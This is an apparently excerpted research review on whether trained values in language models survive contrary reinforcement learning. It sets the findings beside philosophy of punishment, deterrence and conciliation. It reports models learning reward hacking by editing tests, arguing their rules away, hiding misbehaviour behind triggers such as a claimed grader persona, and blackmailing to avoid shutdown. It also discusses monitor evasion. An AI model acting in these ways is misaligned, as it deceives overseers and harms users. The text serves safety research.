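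The delay was also shorter than the simple formula would suggest. In that formula, a preference shifts a model's starting log-odds by a fixed amount, so the same scoring should then move every model's log-odds equally. In the first 60 steps, the log-odds of a harmful answer rose by about 3.9 in gpt-oss-20b and by about 6 in the copy that started at 0.3%. This comparison is rough because the percentages are shares of requests, not probabilities of single responses. The copy's log-odds may have risen more because GRPO makes little further change once a model's responses to a request all score alike, so the model that already gives more harmful answers slows down first.

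### Was it the rule that resisted?

The rule against helping with serious harm did not cause the delay in training. The researchers tested this by deleting the rule from the document, removing the matching criteria from the judges, and repeating the procedure. After 60 steps, the new copy answered 59% of the maths-worded requests harmfully, compared with 55% to 64% for the copies with the rule.

The copy without the rule had also started out cautious, giving harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the maths-worded requests. The reason is unclear. Character training may have taught the copies to stop and check requests against their rules, whatever the rules were about, or imitating selected answers from the original model may have reinforced that model's tendency to refuse.

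Rewarding the model for following the rules at the same time helped more. In some runs, the judge that had enforced the document scored everything except the harmful maths requests, where full answers still earned points. Six runs of this kind reached 16–32% harmful answers after 60 steps and 57–73% after 120. The same scoring also slowed gpt-oss-20b, which had never learned the document's rules and reached 67% in 60 steps. Rewards on other inputs probably slowed the change because the model uses the same parameters for all inputs.

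The effect did not depend on the maths wording. In another run, the researchers began each request with a paragraph in which the user claimed to be John, one of the model's graders, who gives low scores to hedging and partial answers. At first gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to the test requests, with or without this paragraph. After 150 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them with the paragraph and under 1% without it. For 94% of the harmful answers, the grader's wish for full answers appeared in the model's reasoning as a reason to comply, which looks like reward-seeking.

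### Learning to cheat on code

The second kind of opposing RL rewarded models for breaking the rule against gaming evaluations. Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on programming tasks whose scoring the models could exploit, for example by editing the tests. They then measured reward hacking on tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions. A program that follows the instructions can't pass such a test, so every pass counts as a hack. The prompt included an instruction to stop and report any faulty test.

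On one set of these tasks, gpt-oss-20b's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate rose to 52% in the copy whose document said the rules bind because the document assigns them, and to 13% in the copy whose document derived the rules from loyalty to America. Repeat trainings varied so much that the researchers don't treat the difference between these two copies as real.

The copies followed the rule better on tasks unlike those in training. In one set of mostly writing tasks, the prompt reveals a foolish grading method, such as counting phrases like "grateful" in a thank-you note. Even after learning to cheat on code, the copies exploited these grading methods about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did.

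The researchers also mixed questions about the rules, graded by the document's judge, into the coding practice. This didn't reduce hacking on code, but the copies exploited 26% and 24% of the mostly written tasks, compared with 37% for both when the practice was mixed with ordinary chat. Rewarding the rule in conversation seems to have preserved it in conversation but not in coding.

### What survived and what faded

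The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of opposing RL, but not in every run. After learning to cheat, one copy still chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions, but in another training run of the same copy, the rate fell to 46%.

The preference for America often faded even without an opposing reward. A control version of the first experiment replaced the harmful maths requests with harmless ones. The cheese preference stayed between 90% and nearly 100%, but the preference for America ended between 19% and 89%. One guess is that helpful answers about companies tend to be even-handed, which would weaken a national preference, whereas the further training had nothing to do with cheese.

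Honesty held up fairly well after the training on harmful requests. Lying under pressure rose in gpt-oss-20b but barely rose in the copies. But every model became more likely to take harmful actions in simulated office work, such as forwarding confidential documents to an outsider. The rate was 6 to 11 points lower in the control runs, so rewarding harmful answers probably contributed to the increase.

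The reasons given for the rules made little difference. Copies whose documents gave no reason, appealed to the document's authority or appealed to American interests ended up about equally harmful in all but one of the arrangements tested. When the document's judge scored only the requests in ordinary wording, the copy that had learned to defer to the document ended up giving harmful answers 25–31% of the time, compared with 45–65% for the other two.

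The researchers ran character training only once per document, so chance could have hidden a real benefit of reasons or produced that exception. They used versions of one fairly small model and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. A company that trains a larger model on far more material about its rules might instil preferences that last longer under opposing rewards. The experiment shows that such rewards can override character training, but few developers would deliberately reward so many harmful answers, and the results show little about how often this happens by accident.

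### Arguing the rule away

By the end of training on harmful requests, the copies still recalled their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply. One described a shiv as "just a small weapon", and another reasoned that using stolen credit cards was a non-violent crime. gpt-oss-20b argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification.

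Part of the gap arises because the copies more often described the request as harmful or considered whether to answer it. They did so in about 86% of their harmful answers, compared with 24% for gpt-oss-20b. But even among those answers, the copies narrowed a rule to exclude the request in about 72% of cases, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-20b.

The update rule may explain how training could produce such excuses. Suppose a copy gives ten responses to a request and considers its harm rule in all of them. In eight it applies the rule and refuses, and in two it finds an exception and answers fully. Those two responses score higher, so the program makes both their reasoning and their answers more likely. This can happen even if the judge doesn't see the reasoning, as it didn't in this experiment. A model that never considers the rule can learn to answer without such excuses, because it has no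 objection to overcome.

This only explains how the excuses could spread. It doesn't show that the copies needed them. A model might produce an excuse as a formality after training had already determined what it would do, just as a driver who has decided to park on the pavement can usually think of a reason why the sign doesn't apply to him.

Showing the trained copies the document containing their rules again lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 copies tested, but most of the effect of the opposing RL remained. The researchers also started the copies' reasoning with a sentence about checking the document. Compared with a neutral opening sentence, this changed the outcome in 677 of 3,458 cases, including 524 in which an answer became a refusal. If the other 153 changed in the opposite direction, the refusal rate rose by about 11 percentage points.

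Motivated reasoning can also appear when a model has never been trained on the rules it breaks. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to favour certain answers, and then put contrary principles in the prompt. In one setting, the training rewarded compliance with harmful requests and the principles required caution. The other settings involved ordinary choices, such as whether to take a smaller payoff now or a larger one later. One model was trained to recommend the smaller payoff and then given principles that favoured waiting. For another model, the training and the principles were reversed.

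As training went on, the models in all five settings followed the principles less and twisted them more. One model argued that writing a racist essay would help society, because it would make people angry and so draw attention to racism. A larger AI model rated how genuine the reasoning was on a scale of one to five. One of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 responses, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's.

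The results for ordinary choices suggest that the excuses come from a conflict between training and instructions, not from anything specific to harmful requests. However, the main prompt asked each model to give its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less steadily.

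Such reasoning can also mislead an AI monitor that checks for rule-breaking, as Howe and Carroll found with a small one.

### How much contrary training does it take?

Khursheed and colleagues rewarded a large number of harmful answers. Much less training against a learned preference can be enough to change it when the rest of the training doesn't support that preference. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied an invented job in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained one version of the model on a large body of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

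Both versions then learned the job from 8,192 examples. In the first experiment, the charter and profit always favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the charter version followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this training, the charter version followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 46% of the time.

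The 164 examples were only 2% of the total, but at that stage they were the only ones that gave the model any information about which of the two motives to act on. A new clerk might draw the same conclusion if he read the company's code of ethics and then saw his manager ignore it on the only occasions when following it would cost money.

The conflicting examples also made the charter version sensitive to price. Without them, it kept choosing the ship that the charter required even as that ship became more expensive. In Becker's terms, it behaved within the tested range as if no price would change its choice. With the conflicting examples, it departed from the charter more often as the required ship's price rose.

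Yet the two models talked about the charter in much the same way. Both could recite it and said they preferred following rules to making a profit. The model professed the charter but didn't act on it, the reverse of the people Locke complained about, who went to church without believing.

These examples taught the models by imitation, not by penalties. When Baines and colleagues trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead, the earlier documents had less influence. The documents made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter after imitation training on the ambiguous examples, but only 8 points more likely after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, even though the rewards had not opposed the charter. When the model reasoned in writing, it often discussed the charter's ideas, and sometimes quoted its wording, before choosing the profitable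 ship anyway.

Evidence from OpenAI is more encouraging. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, rewarded a model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution in realistic conversations. They then trained both that model and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

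| Test | Without the earlier RL | With RL for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The earlier training gave little protection against the bad advice itself, but much more against bad behaviour unrelated to medicine. Similarly, Khursheed and colleagues found that their copies learned to cheat on code but kept some of their restraint elsewhere.

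The researchers point out an important weakness in the comparison. The second model had missed all the reinforcement learning, not just the part that rewarded good traits. A long course of reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks might have made a model's existing conduct just as hard to change.

### When the tendency is bad and the reward is good

Most of these experiments began with a preference that readers would probably want the model to keep. Developers who use penalties usually want to remove a bad tendency with a good reward instead. The update rule works the same way in both cases, because it depends only on how a response scores against the baseline. Howe and Carroll's models also learned to be cautious as readily as to take risks. So penalties can probably make a bad act rare in the situations where they apply, though some of the old tendency may survive elsewhere.

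The speed of the change is harder to generalise. Developers train models at length to be useful, and a harmful answer is in one sense useful, so rewards for harmful answers may have reinforced something the model was already inclined to do. In the shipping experiment, the same number of contrary examples moved the charter version further than the profit version. Khursheed and colleagues also knew exactly which requests they wanted the model to answer, while a developer trying to stop cheating has to recognise it before penalising it.

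The run with John the grader contains a small test of the reverse case. Partway through, the model began answering harmful requests even without the paragraph that was supposed to trigger this habit, and it gave harmful answers to up to a third of them. The scoring penalised those answers, and by the end the rate had fallen below 1%. With the paragraph in place, where the scoring rewarded harmful answers, the rate was 96%. The penalties seem to have removed a bad tendency only where they applied, much as the formula predicts when a model can recognise the penalised cases.

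Khursheed and colleagues also trained two copies on coding tasks where editing the tests couldn't earn a reward. Hacking then fell below its starting level on one set of contradictory tasks. On another set, it stayed at 0.5% in one copy and rose to 6.4% in the other. Each copy had only one training run, which withheld reward for hacking but added no special penalty.

Rewarding good conduct in one area can also improve conduct in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct only in conversations about health, which made up 5% of the training. The resulting model scored higher for not cheating on impossible coding tasks than a model given the same amount of ordinary training (0.400 against 0.136). In a related test on conversations from many fields, rewarding general helpfulness instead of the good traits produced no significant improvement, so the gain seems to depend on what was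 rewarded and not just on the conversations. But rewarding good traits taught models what to do as well as what to avoid, so these results don't show that the effects of penalising cheating alone would have spread as widely.

Later training on good examples can also hide a bad tendency without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues began with models that had learned to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a narrow bad habit spreads to unrelated matters, so that the model lies about facts or gives dangerous medical advice. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation.

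The models could then pass the usual test questions, but some misbehaved again when asked to write the answer as Python code, a format that resembled the old training. Punished rats similarly pressed the lever again in another chamber.

Mixing good and bad examples had a similar result. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 22% of the same questions in the code format. For GPT-4.1, the figures were under 2.1% and 31%.

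Of these results, this one most resembles a developer trying to correct a bad model, but it did not involve a penalty. The later training showed the models good conversations and never gave a low score to insecure code or to a misaligned answer in the code format. Penalising the misbehaviour in that format might have worked, but the developer would first have had to discover the format, and the misbehaviour did not show up on the ordinary test questions.

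### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Learning to reward hack can lead a model to misbehave more widely, just as learning to write insecure code can. One alternative to penalising the hacking is to change what it means during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of that behaviour and still learned most of the intended skills.

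Cheating can teach a model different things depending on whether it was asked to cheat, because a model that cheats when asked is following instructions. This is why asking a model to cheat could help stop it from cheating, even though the method seems perverse.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a simple example with two small models that did arithmetic puzzles. During training, a line added to the prompt pointed them towards a loophole, and they exploited it nearly every time. Once the researchers removed the line, the models almost never exploited the loophole.

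Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether permission also prevents the wider misbehaviour. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, on coding problems with incorrect tests until it cheated nearly every time. They then scored it on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would deceive users or frame a colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat scored worse than models trained on a version of the problems without loopholes. When the training prompt said that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that had never learned to.

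Developers can't always control the prompts in later training, so Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model praised reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents (higher is worse).

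Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because the model already associated cheating with bad character, and training on more text about cheating strengthened the association. Their evidence comes from another copy, which they trained on documents linking reward hacking to judging acts by their consequences, an association the original model didn't have. When that copy learned to cheat, it started to reason more about consequences. The documents could therefore create a new association, but at this scale they couldn't undo an old one. They came to about 200 million tokens, which is very little compared with the text the model had already been trained on.

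Giving a model permission in the prompt doesn't always work either. Jose and Stastny cite a separate attempt by Golechha and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

It can also leave the same kind of hidden trigger as later training on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with such a prompt behaved well on ordinary questions, but could misbehave when they saw the prompt again or one with a similar form. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger misbehaviour, so telling such a model to be honest might make it dishonest. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when the models trained on their own responses, as they do in reinforcement learning.

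## Do reasons and alternatives work where penalties fail?

Bentham thought punishment needless wherever instruction would end a practice just as well with less harm. In *The Rationale of Punishment*, he applies this to people who spread harmful principles about political, moral or religious duty, whether or not they have "a sincere persuasion of their being beneficial". He says that if the sovereign has to join such a controversy, he should fight error with written argument rather than force. Bentham thinks the sovereign can usually stay out of it, because when one person has an interest in spreading a harmful opinion, other people have an interest in exposing it.

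Bentham concedes that instruction won't stop a speaker who doesn't believe what he preaches. But it may keep other people from adopting his principles, and then his preaching does no harm. He concedes this only about insincere speakers, perhaps because he assumed that sincere ones could be shown their mistake. The climate protester is sincere, and she may have heard all the arguments against blockades and rejected them, so the concession seems to apply to her too. A leaflet might still persuade her half-convinced friends to stay at home, even if it doesn't change her mind.

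Bentham's argument applies better to a pamphlet in favour of blockades than to a blockade itself, which holds up traffic whether or not anyone it delays accepts the principle behind it. Like Locke in his dispute with Proast, Bentham trusts argument more than force in matters of opinion, but here he assumes the principles are harmful.

### Obeying a rule one disagrees with

People sometimes obey a rule they think is mistaken because they believe that whoever made it had the right to. Psychologists call this belief legitimacy. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the social psychologist Tyler (2024) compares legitimacy with the perceived risk of punishment as reasons people obey the law. He concludes that perceived risk reduces offending, but usually not by much. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk accounted for about 5% of the variation in drug use. Tyler says that legitimacy has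 more influence, and that research on courts, the police and everyday law has widely replicated this, but he gives no comparable figure for legitimacy.

According to Tyler, people judge an authority's legitimacy mainly by whether its procedures are fair, and much less by whether they get the outcome they wanted. They want to state their case, get a neutral and respectful hearing, and be told the reasons for the decision.

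Accepting a court's legitimacy requires less of the protester than Bentham's instruction does. A judge who hears her out and explains the ruling might convince her that the court is entitled to forbid the blockade, even if she still thinks the blockade would do good. She would then have a duty to obey as well as a duty to protest. But she may think that a government that ignores the climate has lost its claim to obedience, in which case a courteous judge won't help much. Tyler accepts that deterrence can work where the public neither trusts the authorities nor agrees with them, but the authorities then have to keep up surveillance indefinitely.

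Most of this research is correlational, which is a serious weakness. Researchers ask people what they think of the police and how often they break the law, and look for a connection. But law-abiding people have fewer unpleasant dealings with the police, so obeying the law may lead people to think well of the police, rather than the reverse. Surveys about the risk of punishment have a similar weakness.

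Comparing how well two beliefs predict behaviour can also mislead. Suppose 100 shop assistants all know that a camera films the till. That knowledge can't explain which of them steal, because they all have it, yet removing the camera might double the thefts.

Tyler cites a randomised trial in which police officers at crime hot spots learned to treat people more fairly, and he reports that crime fell. A trial like this can show that the training reduces crime, but it is harder to show that crime fell because people came to see the police as more legitimate.

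### Making the alternative better

The law seldom rewards people for obeying it. In Becker's model, such a reward could help deter an offender, because *b* is her gain beyond her next best option, and a better option makes *b* smaller. Suppose the blockade is worth €300 more to the protester than staying at home, and her chance of punishment is 0.6. The fine has to exceed €500 to deter her. If the transport minister offers activists who stay off the road a meeting, worth €200 to her, her *b* falls to €100 and any fine above about €167 is enough. If she can block the road and still have the meeting, *b* stays at €300 and the fine still has to exceed €500.

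Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, write the expected utility of abstaining from terrorism in the same way as Becker's formula for offending:

EU = *q*·U(*x* + *G*) + (1 − *q*)·U(*x*).

Here *x* is the current situation, *G* is the reward for abstaining, and *q* is the chance of getting that reward. A government can raise the expected utility of abstaining as well as lower that of an attack.

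To test the idea on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, the researchers used a computer program to search 243,448 Reuters articles from 1987 to 2004 and had assistants check the results. They found 6,070 actions by the Israeli government towards militants and civilians, over 90% of them directed at Palestinians, and scored each action on a seven-point scale from full concessions to deadly repression. They also counted 1,208 Palestinian attacks on Israeli targets. They then estimated how the number of attacks in a month varied with Israel's actions the month before, allowing for the number of attacks in each of the previous four months.

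The table gives their results for three periods. The percentages and turning points follow from the published coefficients.

| Period | Conciliatory actions in an average month | Attacks after more conciliation | Attacks after one more repressive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First uprising (1987–1993) | 4 | Rise up to about 7 actions, then fall | No clear change |
| Oslo peace process (1993–2000) | 10 | Rise up to about 12 actions, then fall | No clear change |
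| Second uprising (2000–2004) | 8 | 5% fewer per action | 2% more |

During the second uprising, a month with five more conciliatory actions was followed by about 24% fewer attacks the next month, while a month with 14 more repressive actions was followed by about 34% more. Increases of five and 14 actions were typical month-to-month changes in that period. Repression was not associated with a statistically significant decrease in attacks in any of the three periods.

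The two earlier periods support conciliation less than Dugan and Chenoweth suggest. As the number of conciliatory actions in a month increased, attacks rose to a peak before the fall that they stress. On their coefficients for the first uprising, Israel had to take about 15 such actions, nearly four times the average, before attacks dropped below the level predicted for a month with none. For the Oslo years, the figure is about 25. Dugan and Chenoweth guess that attacks rose at first because a handful of gestures made Palestinians doubt that Israel was sincere.

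In the second uprising, gestures towards Palestinians in general, such as announcing troop withdrawals or criticising abuses, preceded fewer attacks. Concessions to particular militants, such as releasing prisoners, had no clear effect. Dugan and Chenoweth point out that armed groups need recruits and money from the people around them. Conciliation might therefore reduce attacks without changing any bomber's mind, much as Bentham's instruction protects the audience without changing the speaker.

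The Israeli government chose when to conciliate, and may have done so when it already expected a lull. The study also can't show what conciliation would achieve alone, because Israel took at least one repressive action in every month. Dugan and Chenoweth would still punish people who break the law.

Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, argue that news reports may give a distorted picture too, since governments publicise their concessions and hide their repression. They repeated part of the analysis for 1987 to 1992, using mainly declassified Israeli security records, and found no support for an effect of conciliation. This weakens the already weak case for conciliation in the first uprising, but their data don't cover the second, where the case is strongest.

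An alternative must also be acceptable to the agent. Ginges and colleagues found that offers of money made moral absolutists angrier, while a symbolic concession from the other side calmed them. The protester might accept a meeting with the minister but angrily refuse money.

### Training a model on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compares giving a model examples of good behaviour with giving it examples that also explain why the behaviour is good. The researchers were trying to fix a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They attribute this to the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but the scenarios had the model working on its own with tools.

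The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted similar temptations. Its average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

For the next attempt, the researchers generated responses under an instruction to think carefully about the right course of action and be open about it, then removed the instruction before training. The model resisted temptation in these responses too, but discussed the ethics of the choice more often. After this training, the rate was about 3%. The comparison is imperfect because the best instruction also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people.

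In the researchers' most efficient method, Claude advised a *user* who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round oversight, instead of facing that dilemma itself. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Bentham's condition was that instruction should work as well "at a cheaper rate", and here one kind of instruction took about 28 times as many tokens as another to get the same result. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's document about the values it wants Claude to have), the misconduct rate was 19%.

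The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated test of conduct than the models trained on scenarios resembling the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios.

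In other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. The benefits of the constitutional documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested explanations more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec sets out how a model should behave. Their method trains a model on many documents about its spec before further training on how to act. They compared a spec containing only rules with one that also explained the values behind the same rules. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to excuse breaking it.

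The evidence is less clear on how much documents can improve behaviour that a model has not practised. In the shipping experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about all seven clauses of the charter, then gave them practice with only five. The documents raised a large model's compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model's only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. They also invented a programming language with eight unusual rules. Models that had read about all eight and practised four became less likely to follow the other four.

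### When later rewards agree with the reasons, and when they don't

Khursheed and colleagues found that the reasons for a rule made little difference once training rewarded the model for breaking it. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, where the later rewards and the reasons favoured the same conduct. In the formula for the best policy, earlier training can make an act more likely from the start. Rewards for the same act make it more likely still, while rewards for the opposite act can cancel the effect of the earlier training. So a model could keep a lesson through one course of reinforcement learning and lose it in another, even if it had learned it equally well both times. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe that their own methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking if the scoring encouraged it.

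The studies also tested reasons under different conditions. In the blackmail tests, the model faced a kind of situation that its original safety training had hardly covered, so a general reason could guide it. With the maths-worded requests, training rewarded the model thousands of times for responding in a specific way. A new employee who understands why the firm protects customers' data will probably handle an unfamiliar request well, but she is much less certain to keep doing so if her manager pays her a bonus for every file she leaks.

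But opposing rewards can't explain everything, because Khursheed and colleagues saw little difference between their documents even before those rewards began. This may be because every copy, including the one whose document gave no reasons, learned from examples of considering the rules before deciding. Kutasov and colleagues compared responses that included ethical reasoning with responses that often didn't, whereas Khursheed and colleagues compared justifications for rules that every copy had already learned to consult.

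The justifications were also rather odd, and better ones might have had more effect. One document forbade helping with serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason leaves out the people who would be harmed, and a model that followed it might have no reason to refuse to help with harm that nobody would trace back to America.

### Persuasion or alteration?

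Training a model on reasons works like other training on text. The program adjusts the parameters to make the words more likely, and it would do the same for a terrible argument. The model can't reject an update the way the protester can throw away a leaflet after reading it. Hampton might therefore see this training as closer to conditioning than to teaching, which suggests that the model recognises a good reason and acts on it.

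Still, a process that alters a model can also persuade it. A lecture that persuades a student also changes her brain. She was persuaded if she believes the conclusion because of the argument and would reconsider if she learned the argument was bad. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in a model's behaviour without deciding whether it understands anything the way people do.

Cases where a rule and the reason for it require different actions could help show which one a model has learned. Suppose a model learns not to give out customers' addresses because a stranger might use one to find and hurt somebody. If it has learned the reason, it should tell a customer which address is on her own account. It should also refuse to send a stranger a photograph of her front door, even though the rule doesn't mention photographs. A model that has learned only the rule may get both wrong.

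The advice experiment is some evidence of this sort, since training Claude to advise people on their dilemmas improved its conduct when it faced dilemmas itself. But Claude may have learned to imitate a certain kind of character. Kutasov and colleagues wrote reasons into their stories, though they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. They also found that models gave different answers about "what Claude thinks" and "what you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model might be able to explain Claude's views without sharing them, as a pupil might with her school's views on honesty.

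A model's strong defence of a view is poor evidence that reasons persuaded it. Jose and Stastny tested their model with hostile prompts and debates, and it defended reward hacking more than the original model did. But learning to cheat still made it misbehave more widely, as though its opinion didn't affect what it learned next. A model can also do well on tests like these by being stubborn, whereas an agent persuaded by reasons should resist bad counterarguments but change its mind in response to good ones.

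Researchers could also test a model without changing its parameters, by putting an argument in the prompt and seeing whether the model chooses differently. If strong arguments changed its choices and weak ones of the same length didn't, the model would at least be responding to the quality of the argument. Researchers could then train separate copies of the model on the strong and the weak arguments for the same rule and compare how the copies behave in new situations. If the copies behaved alike, the quality of the arguments would have made no difference to what they learned.

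Khursheed and colleagues come close to this comparison with their three documents. But the model behaved much the same with the document that gave no reasons as with the other two, so the experiment can't show whether the model ignores the quality of reasons or had no good reasons to respond to.
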